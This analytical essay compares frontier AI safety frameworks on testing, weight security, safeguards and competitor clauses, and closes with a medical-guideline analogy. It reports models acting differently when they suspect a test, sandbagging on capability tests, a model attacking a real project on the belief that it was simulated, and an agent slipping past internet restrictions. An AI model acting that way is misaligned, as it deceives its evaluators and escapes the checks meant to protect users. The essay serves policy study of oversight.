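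The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures. In Anthropic's automated audits of behaviour, an investigator reviews each transcript using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. A judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test, from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's belief that it was being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made.

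| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The models may suspect a test more often than this, because transcripts where the suspicion made no difference score 5 or less. The figures also don't measure whether the suspicion made the models behave better or worse. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect for Mythos 5.2.

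Suppose a model suspects a test in 43 of 100 runs and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in 3 of the other 57. The tester reports a misbehaviour rate of 3%, but the rate in runs where the model suspects nothing is about 5%. If the model suspected a test in 95 runs, the tester would probably see no misbehaviour in the remaining five, so the reported result would improve even though the model had become no safer.

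The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks it is being tested may take risks it would otherwise avoid. For example, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while giving poor reasons for thinking it was simulated. A tester who doesn't know which effect is larger can't simply correct for the bias.

Capability tests have a related problem, because a model could answer badly on purpose to seem harmless. OpenAI's framework lists a model that can "subtly underperform when instructed" as an example of its lowest tier for loss of control. Further training on the dangerous task can sometimes reveal the hidden ability, which is another reason to prefer the EU Code's rule on elicitation to a vague promise of effort.

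Models' ability to recognise tests weakens every document that relies on testing before release, however strict its rules are. Even with 20 business days and full access, an independent evaluator may still be testing a model that recognises the test. Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved that, a model's suspicion that it was being tested would matter much less, but the only way to confirm it is to compare the model's behaviour in situations it believes are real with its behaviour in those it doesn't.

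NIST's advice to test in conditions like those of actual use helps here, because realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. Monitoring after release also helps, but it can't prevent the first serious incident, and it doesn't cover a model used only inside the company unless the company also monitors its own staff's use.

### Settling the disagreements

Better records would make some of the disputes about timing easy to resolve. Developers could publish when staff first used each model and when testing for each danger finished. If developers regularly discovered dangerous abilities weeks after staff began using a model, Google and OpenAI would have a strong reason to test earlier. If this almost never happened, a test before release might be enough for most risks.

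To test how much time elicitation needs, a developer could compare the results of one team given 20 business days with a model and another given six months. A small difference would suggest that the EU Code's example of 20 business days is long enough, while a large one would show how much OpenAI should add to its lower bounds. Repeating the exercise on older models would take few resources and also show how much users' tools had improved since those models were released.

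Two groups of experts could separately judge, from the same evidence, whether a model had crossed a threshold. If they usually agreed, Anthropic's preference for judgement over pass marks would look much more reasonable. Frequent disagreement would mean that the outcome depended too much on who was judging, and developers would need firmer rules even if those rules led to some mistakes. Someone other than the developer should choose at least one group, which would also test Gyges's worry about reviewers too close to the company.

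Researchers have to experiment on the models themselves to learn how much test awareness changes their behaviour. They could run the same scenario in an artificial version and a realistic one, or use interpretability tools to suppress a model's belief that it is in a test. If the model's behaviour hardly changed, testing before release would remain useful even for models that recognise most tests. If it changed a lot, developers would have to rely less on a model's good behaviour and more on safeguards that work when it behaves badly.

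## Safeguards compared, and how a competitor's conduct changes them

After a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to decide how well to protect the weights, what to let users do with the model and whether to continue. Some policies make these decisions depend partly on what competitors do. A developer that would normally need strong filters may be able to justify weaker ones if another company already offers a similar model with hardly any.

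### Protecting the weights

Google recommends a security level for each of its critical thresholds. The levels are numbered on RAND's scale, but Google adopts only RAND's goals for each level, not its lists of concrete measures.

| Google's critical threshold | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people who would gain most from the model probably couldn't steal it |
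| Cyberattack | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences can adapt, and higher security would slow innovation |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm develops slowly and society can defend itself |
| Acceleration of AI research | 3 | A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones, though much of the speed comes from the systems around it |
| Automation of a research team | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities |

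Level 2+ may include specialists in insider threats, identity checks on staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock searches for intruders. Level 3 may add controls that stop anyone from accessing the weights alone. At Level 4, Google may also isolate the weights and strengthen its data centres.

The argument for stopping at Level 2+ for weapons has a gap, because whoever steals the weights need not be the one who uses them. A skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging. Level 2+ offers some protection against such groups, but it may not be enough.

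Anthropic's recommendation for models that help create novel weapons is much stricter, at roughly SL4. For known weapons, it asks the industry only for precautions against opportunistic theft. For its own models, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 in both cases, and to apply them to more kinds of use for novel weapons. In May 2025, the month those protections took effect, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. Google's Level 2+ includes extra measures against insiders, so the two companies have reached different conclusions about much the same threat.

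Anthropic's own plan specifies no security level for automated research. Its SL4 recommendation also depends on whether other developers are bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers in such a regime would not need to protect their weights from each other, so the required security would depend on the strongest attackers outside it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists security practices rather than the kinds of attackers a developer must withstand. For a model rated High, it requires strong multi-factor authentication, limited access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and outside audits. OpenAI aligns these controls with general security standards such as ISO 27001 but doesn't name a RAND security level. An auditor could easily check whether staff use multi-factor authentication, but would still not know whether the controls together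 could withstand a crime syndicate.

The EU Code requires each signatory to set a *security goal* naming the attackers its protections should withstand. These must include insiders, non-state outside groups and any other attackers the company expects. The Code's third draft, from March 2025, set a minimum of RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, but the final text dropped it. Google's Level 2+ would probably have fallen short of the draft's minimum, but it can satisfy the final text if Google justifies it. The attackers in the final text are close to those RAND lists for SL3, so the main change was the removal of a fixed standard for how strong an attack the protections must withstand.

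The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But one company's decision to publish its weights can free many others from this commitment. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but does not set a required level of security.

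### Filters, identity checks and monitoring

Developers mostly use the same deployment safeguards. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, block others with classifiers, look for suspicious accounts and pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. Their policies differ more in what a developer must show about how well these safeguards work.

Anthropic comes closest to setting a minimum strength for safeguards. For models that help with known weapons, it promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on written rules about what to allow. Trusted users can get exemptions, so a vaccine laboratory could ask questions that the filters would otherwise block. Anthropic expects to keep this promise whatever its competitors do.

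OpenAI builds its safeguards around claims. For each plausible way a malicious user could cause severe harm, the company must establish at least one of the following:

- The user can't get dangerous help from the model, even with jailbreaks.
- Monitoring will stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Only people who can be trusted not to cause this harm have access.

OpenAI then chooses a way to measure each safeguard and a target for it to meet. It might record how long staff take to fix a new jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester with a given budget can create without detection. These are good measures because they reflect the difficulties a real attacker would face. But OpenAI offers them only as examples, and its framework sets no targets.

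Safeguards may be weaker in combination than they appear, because the same attack can defeat more than one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in separate tests a filter stops 95 of 100 dangerous attempts and monitoring catches 80 of 100 in time. If the two fail independently, only 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. If the jailbreaks that get past the filter also get past the monitor, as many as 5 could succeed. A developer should therefore test the safeguards together as well as separately.

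Google's staff improve and test safeguards until the appropriate internal body judges the residual risk acceptable, rather than applying a fixed set. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case. User verification is one possible safeguard. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own employees.

Safeguards against a misaligned model have to work even if every user is honest. OpenAI may argue that the model can't act alone, that it has reliable values, that it follows instructions, that monitors would catch it, or that the system gives it no means of causing harm. OpenAI can check the last claim with a "canary evaluation", in which the model tries to break a deliberately weak version of the real controls. If the model fails to break the weak version, the real controls will probably hold for now.

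The Hugging Face break-in showed the need for such checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, or training through trial and reward. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft. If OpenAI adopts the training requirement, it will go further than Google, which requires safety cases for deployment but not for further training.

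### When must a developer stop?

| Document | When deployment must stop or wait | When development must stop or wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | In two scenarios that depend on competitors | In the same two scenarios |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 | At High or Critical, until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
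| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | If residual risk is above the acceptable level | By implication, under the same condition |
| Google: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | If residual risk is unacceptable or security inadequate | By implication, if security is inadequate |
| EU Code | If the company can't judge the risks acceptable | Under the same condition |
| SB 53 | No rule of its own; the company must follow its framework | No rule of its own; the company must follow its framework |
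| NIST framework | If catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them | Under the same condition |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No rule | No rule |

OpenAI's wording is the bluntest. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had no such standard and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

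Astra arrived before OpenAI had finished rewriting the framework, and OpenAI described the safeguards for Astra in blog posts instead. That may satisfy the clause, which does not require the standard to appear in the framework or an outsider to approve it. A halt of this kind can therefore end as soon as the company writes a standard it considers good enough. OpenAI must still put sufficient safeguards in place during development, but it judges for itself what is sufficient.

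Google's rule on development is narrower. Before it trains a dangerous model further, Google requires adequate security but not filters or other deployment safeguards. This suits dangers from outsiders better than the danger that the model itself might misbehave during training.

### The clauses about competitors

OpenAI's clause lets it adjust its own requirements for a kind of danger if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

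These conditions are serious, but another part of the same framework is less strict. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models and their known protections. The framework attaches none of the conditions above to this step. The group could therefore accept a weaker safeguard because of a competitor's deployment without formally lowering the company's requirements or telling anyone.

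Google considers other public models when it routinely assesses misuse risk. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google says "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The policy doesn't require Google to announce that it has relied on this comparison or to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Google may also accept less than its recommended security level if its protections "match or exceed" those on models with similar capabilities or risks, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the dangers. It says its recommendations will be of limited use unless the whole field adopts them.

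Google and OpenAI both measure uplift against a world without modern AI, but they let current competitors influence their safeguards. A competitor's release can't bring a model back below a fixed threshold, but it can make the threshold matter less, because the developer may decide that a model still classed as dangerous needs less protection.

Anthropic describes three scenarios in which its competitors' conduct leads it to promise more. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research.

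- **Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it requires a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will hold back development and deployment if necessary, but only while it believes it is well ahead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can.
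- **General upleveling.** If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The commitments to delay do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic would not have a clear lead, and its competitors would not all have strong protections. Its announcement in November that it had met the research threshold did not obviously change this. Amodei puts the gap between American companies at a few months, so it would be hard to find clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even outside the scenarios its commitments cover, and it did delay its next model, but it made no promise to pause in such cases.

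Anthropic has separate requirements for cases where it determines that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but justifies continuing partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. Its Risk Report must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, what the benefits of continuing are, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the comparison plays a major role.

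This procedure makes it harder to use a competitor as an excuse but doesn't forbid doing so. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. This could show readers that the industry had become dangerous even if each company's contribution looked modest.

Under the EU Code, by contrast, a company may do less assessment if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. OpenAI cites this rule as a reason not to update a Model Report. But the reference model must normally have completed the full process and had its risks judged acceptable, and the company must know enough about how it works, so a competitor's poorly protected model would not qualify. The Code has no general clause that lets a company accept a higher risk because a competitor already poses it, though a company might try to write such a comparison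 into its own criteria.

### Two developers who each cite the other

Suppose two developers both use Google's rule on security, and each trains a model that can automate a research team. The recommended security is Level 4, but both companies have reached only Level 3. Each judges its security adequate because it matches the other's. Both are following their policies, even though neither is ready for the leading state hackers whom Level 4 is meant to withstand.

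The same reasoning can weaken safeguards on use over time. Suppose that 2 in 100 serious attempts to get weapons help succeed against either company's filters, and that attackers always choose the weaker product. Each company considers a release acceptable if it raises the attackers' success rate by no more than 2 percentage points above what the competitor's product already allows. Stricter filters block some harmless requests, so both companies have a commercial reason to relax their filters.

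| Release | Success against the competitor's model | Success against the new model | Increase the developer counts | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 2 in 100 | 4 in 100 | 2 points | 2 points |
| B's first | 4 in 100 | 6 in 100 | 2 points | 4 points |
| A's second | 6 in 100 | 8 in 100 | 2 points | 6 points |
| B's second | 8 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 2 points | 8 points |

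After four releases, attackers succeed five times as often as at the start, yet every release met the rule. If each company had instead promised to keep the success rate below 5% whatever its competitor did, B would have broken its promise with its first release.

One company would also find it hard to reverse the process alone. If only A restored its original filters, attackers would use B's model and still succeed 10 times in 100. If only B did so, they would use A's and succeed 8 times. If both did, the rate would fall to 2. Two separate assessments of marginal risk would therefore miss most of the danger, because A acting alone removes none of it and B removes 2 points, while together they remove 8.

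Real policies are vaguer than this rule, and Google's doesn't specify how large an increase is acceptable. Its wording doesn't require staff to refuse the first increase or count the total since the start, though they could do either. Each release would look like a small change.

OpenAI's formal clause would prevent this spiral if both companies had it and measured their safeguards accurately. The two products start out equally protective, so the clause would let neither company relax its safeguards. But a company's testers may find its competitor's filters easier to defeat than its own, because the company has already fixed the jailbreaks they know best. It could then wrongly conclude that the competitor's product is less protective.

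Suppose A's testers succeed 2 times in 100 against A's model and 5 times against B's. A could relax its filters until its testers succeed 4 times against its own model and still believe it is the stricter company. B's testers might now succeed 8 times against A's model, so B could relax its filters until its testers succeed 7 times against B's model. Each company announces its change and believes the other is less careful. Sharing the evidence, as OpenAI's clause requires, could expose the mistake, but only if the companies compare their tests before they relax their filters.

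A careless third company, C, creates a different problem. If attackers succeed 30 times in 100 against C's model, A and B could both weaken their safeguards until attackers succeed 29 times in 100, and still be more protective than C. They could also argue that they had not raised the overall risk, since attackers could already use C's model. But if C later improved its filters or went out of business, the risk would hardly fall, because attackers could by then get almost the same help from A or B.

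Anthropic's promise on classifiers limits this problem for known weapons, because the classifiers' minimum strength does not depend on what anyone else does. For other risks, the main protection is that Anthropic would have to explain the comparison publicly and might need extra approval.

### Would a lone pause help?

The best defence of these clauses is that a company that is stricter than its competitors can lose a great deal while preventing very little harm. A determined attacker whom it refuses will go to a competitor. The company also loses customers whose harmless questions its filters blocked, and perhaps the income that pays for its safety research. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to training when it rewrote its policy.

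This defence works best for misuse, where someone can use one model in place of another. It works badly for misalignment, because the risk that B's model will sabotage B's research doesn't make A's model any less likely to sabotage A's. Google's policy seems to reflect this difference, since it includes other public models as a factor in assessing safeguards against misuse but doesn't list them for automated research or misalignment. OpenAI's clause covers all three of its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, where the argument is much weaker.

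Even for misuse, the defence depends on attackers knowing which product is weakest and being able to switch easily. Some will be careless or stick with a product they already use, and each switch gives another company a chance to notice them. A second strict company also leaves attackers with one fewer alternative. So A's filters could prevent some attacks even while B's remain weak.

The main criticism is that every company can cite another's conduct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related objection to Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic leads the market and others copy its good practices. He argues that leading also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that the safety standard at the top is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

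The frameworks contain some evidence for Amodei's view. OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew partly on Meta's policy for its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Companies evidently do copy each other's useful ideas, but the ideas that spread may not all raise standards. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI introduced its own clause about competitors six months later, though that doesn't prove it copied the idea.

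OpenAI's September pause shows that a company can stop alone when something has gone wrong, although outsiders can't check how much it lost by doing so. OpenAI had slowed some of its training in August. It later disclosed that in September it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The September pause followed several incidents. In one, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images.

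Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was different because, according to 凤凰网, the company said no safety incident had caused it. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that cites Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence against the idea that investors always penalize caution, because it covers only one morning's trading and the same announcement included proposals that would also slow competitors.

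The same announcement gives a rough measure of how much more Anthropic would do if everyone had to. Acting alone, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

Other companies have shown interest in slowing down together. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that in September Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the company might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other developers. Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. This is some evidence that one company's caution can spread. But both companies had also faced the same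 worrying incidents, and calling for standards is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying work.

An agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, which is one reason to prefer legislation. The companies also need a measure they can all use. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from models that reason before they answer. A shared limit would remove the excuse in the example of A and B, but only if both could trust the measurement.

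An agreement among American companies might still leave a careless competitor abroad. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The two disagree about how much a country should give up before others agree to do the same, a question A and B face on a smaller scale.

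Better evidence about misuse would be easier to collect. Companies could check whether users they ban for seeking help with weapons soon appear on a competitor's service. If most do, one company's strict filters achieve little on their own, and the case for common rules is stronger. If many give up, a company that relaxes its filters because of a competitor adds more risk than it thinks. A safety institute could also run the same jailbreak tests on every major model, so A and B wouldn't have to rely on their own estimates of who is stricter.

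## How medicine separates honest disagreement from interest in conflicting guidelines

A company that relaxes its filters because a competitor's are weak may have judged the risk correctly, but it also stands to gain customers. Medical guidelines have long raised a similar problem. A radiologists' society that recommends more mammograms may be right about the benefits, but its members earn money from reading them. Many medical bodies advise on the same questions, and researchers have tried to measure how much of their disagreement comes from interest.

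### Breast cancer screening

Mammograms can find cancers early enough to save lives. They also cause false alarms and *overdiagnosis*, the discovery of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Medical bodies have argued for decades about when women at average risk should start having mammograms, and how often.

They have mostly argued from the same trials, which began enrolling women more than 30 years ago. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent expert panel, relied on an earlier analysis of these trials for its latest advice. According to its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024), screening cut breast cancer deaths by 33% among women in their sixties, but by only 8% among those aged 39 to 49. The confidence interval for the younger group ran from a 25% reduction to a 2% increase, so the trials leave room for disagreement about women in their forties.

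In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) raised its recommended starting age for mammography screening from 40 to 50, while the American Cancer Society still advised yearly mammograms from 40, according to *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening*. *Rational and Irrational Issues in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that some medical experts called the panel "idiots". The American Cancer Society raised its own starting age to 45 in 2015, and the USPSTF returned to 40 in 2024.

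| Body | Advice for women in their forties | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| American College of Radiology and Society of Breast Imaging | Start at 40 | Every year |
| American Cancer Society | Start at 45, with the option of starting at 40 | Every year until 54, then every two years or yearly |
| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (October 2024) | Start at 40 | Every one or two years |
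| USPSTF (2024) | Start at 40 | Every two years |
| American College of Physicians (2026) | Discuss, and screen those who want it; start everyone at 50 | Every two years |
| Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2024 draft) | No systematic screening; decide after discussion | Every two or three years |

The most useful comparison is between the American (USPSTF) and Canadian task forces on breast cancer screening. The Canadian draft appeared a month after the USPSTF's final advice. Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Breast Cancer (Update)* (2024) lists, among the evidence reviews behind the draft, a summary of the USPSTF's own draft review with minor adaptations. Yet the USPSTF recommended screening for all women in their forties, and the Canadian task force did not.

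Different values could explain this. In the USPSTF's models, starting at 40 instead of 50 prevents about 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening. It also adds about two overdiagnosed cancers and roughly 500 false alarms, an increase of about 60%, to 1,376. That is about 400 extra false alarms for each death prevented. Two panels that agreed on every number could still reasonably disagree about whether the benefit justifies the harms.

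The same applies to the screening interval. The USPSTF estimates that yearly screening would cause about 50% more false alarms and overdiagnosed cancers than screening every two years, and it prefers two years because the balance of benefits and harms is better. The radiologists give more weight to the additional lives saved. The two groups also disagree about the facts. The radiologists put overdiagnosis at 10% of cancers or less in their reply to the American College of Physicians, reproduced in The ASCO Post's *ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines*. The USPSTF cites trials that suggest about 11% to 19%.

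The bodies also have different jobs. NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* notes that the USPSTF's recommendation triggered wider insurance coverage in the United States. The American College of Physicians mainly advises doctors. A panel whose advice determines what insurers pay for might hesitate to leave a decision to individual patients and their doctors, although the USPSTF says it considers only benefits and harms.

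Advice on when to start routine breast screening has partly converged on age 40, but no new trial with an unscreened group settled the question. The USPSTF cited new modelling and rising cancer rates among younger women. The American College of Physicians drew on the reviews behind the American, Canadian and European guidelines, and in April 2026 kept 50 as the starting age for routine screening. Its advice in *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026) is close to the Canadian draft.

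In Canada, political decisions about screening came before the evidence was settled. The task force was already facing controversy over its advice when its work stopped in March 2025, and the federal government launched a replacement in June 2026, according to rdnewsNOW's *Canada launches new preventive health advisory committee after disbanding task force* (2026). Gerrard (2026) reports in *Breast cancer screening age drops to 40* that Manitoba will lower its screening age to 40 on 31 December. Two documents can therefore give the same number even if their issuers haven't resolved their disagreement.

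### Do radiologists recommend more screening?

One study tested whether panel members' specialties predicted the panel's advice. It covered 12 guidelines on screening women in their forties, published between 2005 and 2011, with 178 physician authors. Eight of the 12 recommended routine screening. All five panels with a radiologist recommended it, compared with three of the seven without one.

Twelve guidelines are very few, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. If the five panels with a radiologist were assigned at random among the 12 guidelines, all five would fall among the eight in favour of routine screening about 7% of the time. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) quotes the study's odds ratio of 6.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to infinity. The interval has no upper limit because no panel with a radiologist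 advised against routine screening. Its lower limit is below 1, so including a radiologist might even have made a panel less likely to recommend routine screening.

The study found clearer differences in specialty and publication record. Primary care physicians made up 38% of authors on guidelines that recommended routine screening and 90% on those that did not. Lead authors who had recently published more on breast disease were also more likely to favour routine screening. But neither result shows that interest caused the advice. Someone who believes in screening may choose to study it, and an organisation that already favours it may invite radiologists onto its panel. Radiologists may also know more about mammograms.

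Yee's *Do payouts influence mammography guidelines?* reports another study, which found that financial ties to companies were equally rare among people who wrote cautious screening guidelines and those who wrote more intensive ones. That doesn't rule out other financial interests, since a radiologist with no company ties still earns a living from scans.

### What the 2020 Cochrane review found

The broadest evidence comes from *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 21 studies. The review, also published by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, compared how often documents favoured a drug or device when their authors had financial conflicts and when they had none. It found a relative risk of 1.26, which means that if 50 of 100 documents without conflicts were favourable,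 63 of 100 with conflicts would be.

| What the researchers compared | Sample | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four kinds together | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |
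| Votes of individual committee members | 17,816 | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 |

Every estimate is above 1, but none of the four kinds of document gives a statistically significant result alone. The combined estimate is statistically significant, although the researchers added that analysis after planning the review. The votes show a smaller effect in the same direction.

Confounding is a bigger worry than sample size. Suppose a new cancer drug works very well. Its maker hires many specialists as consultants, and most guidelines recommend the drug because it works. A researcher who compared these guidelines with others about weaker drugs would find that authors with conflicts of interest were more favourable, even if the money had influenced nobody. Fifteen of the 21 studies did not adequately account for confounding, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

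Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* concluded, on weak evidence, that financial conflicts are associated with favourable recommendations. It found only one study on the effect of specialty, covering 12 mammography guidelines, and called that effect uncertain. It advises readers to use documents by authors without financial conflicts where they can. This advice seems right despite the weak evidence, since a reader loses little by choosing the unconflicted guideline. But these studies don't justify dismissing a recommendation only because its author has an interest.

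### Separating evidence from advice

Medicine's best way to separate honest disagreement from interest is to make guideline panels show which part of a recommendation is evidence and which part is judgement. More than 110 organisations endorse GRADE, a method that requires panels to rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

The first rating is the *certainty of the evidence*, which can be high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high, and evidence from observational studies starts as low. A panel then considers problems such as bias, small samples, conflicting results, and studies of the wrong patients or outcomes.

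The second is the *strength of the recommendation*. A recommendation is strong if almost every well-informed patient would make the same choice, and weak if most would but a minority with different values would not. The American College of Physicians' advice for women in their forties is much like a weak recommendation, because it leaves the choice to the patient.

A panel should not normally give strong advice on low-certainty evidence. Lima and colleagues call such advice a red flag, but they list a few exceptions, including potential catastrophic harm. OpenAI's decision to tighten its safeguards before it was sure about Astra fits this exception well. Under GRADE, the company would have published its certainty in the evidence separately from the strength of its precaution, so that critics could dispute either one without disputing the other.

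The exception also needs limits, because an issuer could use the word "catastrophic" to justify almost any rule. A panel should at least explain how the harm could happen and what drawbacks the precaution would have.

Disagreement is easier to understand when panels state their values openly. In the screening example, one panel might say it would accept 600 false alarms to prevent one death, and another only 200. If screening from age 40 causes about 400 false alarms for each death prevented, the first panel would recommend it and the second would not. Readers could then see that the panels disagreed about what matters and choose the advice closer to their own view.

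### Limiting members with conflicts

Many organisations also restrict who may vote. The USPSTF excludes members with serious conflicts from authorship. On the Canadian working group, oncologists gave advice but did not vote, its chair told MDedge (*New Canadian BC Guidelines Emphasize Personal Choice*). The radiology societies, which asked the American College of Physicians to "defer to breast cancer diagnosis and treatment experts", would object to this, but a specialist can explain what a scan detects without deciding how many false alarms are acceptable to save one life. Similarly, an AI developer can test its own model without choosing the threshold.

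Stricter rules on conflicts of interest may change what guideline panels recommend. *ENGINE*, a paper on surgical guidelines, describes two versions of one guideline, the second written under stricter rules. Strong recommendations fell from 27% of the total to 5%, and strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence fell from 21.5% to 4.3%. Other things may also have changed between the versions, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

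Disclosure alone is a weaker safeguard, partly because authors often don't disclose. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 guidelines and found that 135 of their 254 authors had conflicts, but only one guideline included a disclosure statement. Organisations also break their own rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* looked at 41 organisations that required most panel members to be free of conflicts, and found that 25 had produced a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to industry.

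### Four tests for AI guidance

The medical evidence suggests four questions to ask when two AI safety documents disagree. The answers can't prove a motive, but each can make a given explanation more or less likely.

One way to test whether interest explains conflicting guidelines is to see whether issuers with the same interest still disagree. The USPSTF, the Canadian task force and the American College of Physicians all have much less to gain from extra mammograms than radiologists do, yet they give different advice for women in their forties, so income from scans can't explain their disagreement. The test works only if the interests really are the same, and it reveals little when issuers agree, because the same answer may suit them all.

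Revisions that nearly always favour the issuer can be a sign of interest. The USPSTF raised its starting age and later lowered it, as one might expect from a panel following uncertain evidence. If a company made ten revisions of similar importance, each equally likely to make its work easier or harder, nine or more would favour the company only about 1% of the time. Real revisions are rarely so independent, since several may respond to the same discovery. Readers should therefore check whether new evidence came before each change and whether it would have persuaded someone with nothing to gain.

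One test is whether the same issuer writes differently when someone else sets the terms, as with the guideline in *ENGINE*. Another example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which tightened its conflict-of-interest rules for advisory committees in 2008. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that this may explain why a study of later meetings found a weaker link between conflicts and favourable votes. OpenAI's voluntary and legal frameworks allow a similar comparison. But a legal document also serves a different purpose, so differences in wording may reflect lawyers' caution about liability more than the company's view of the risk.

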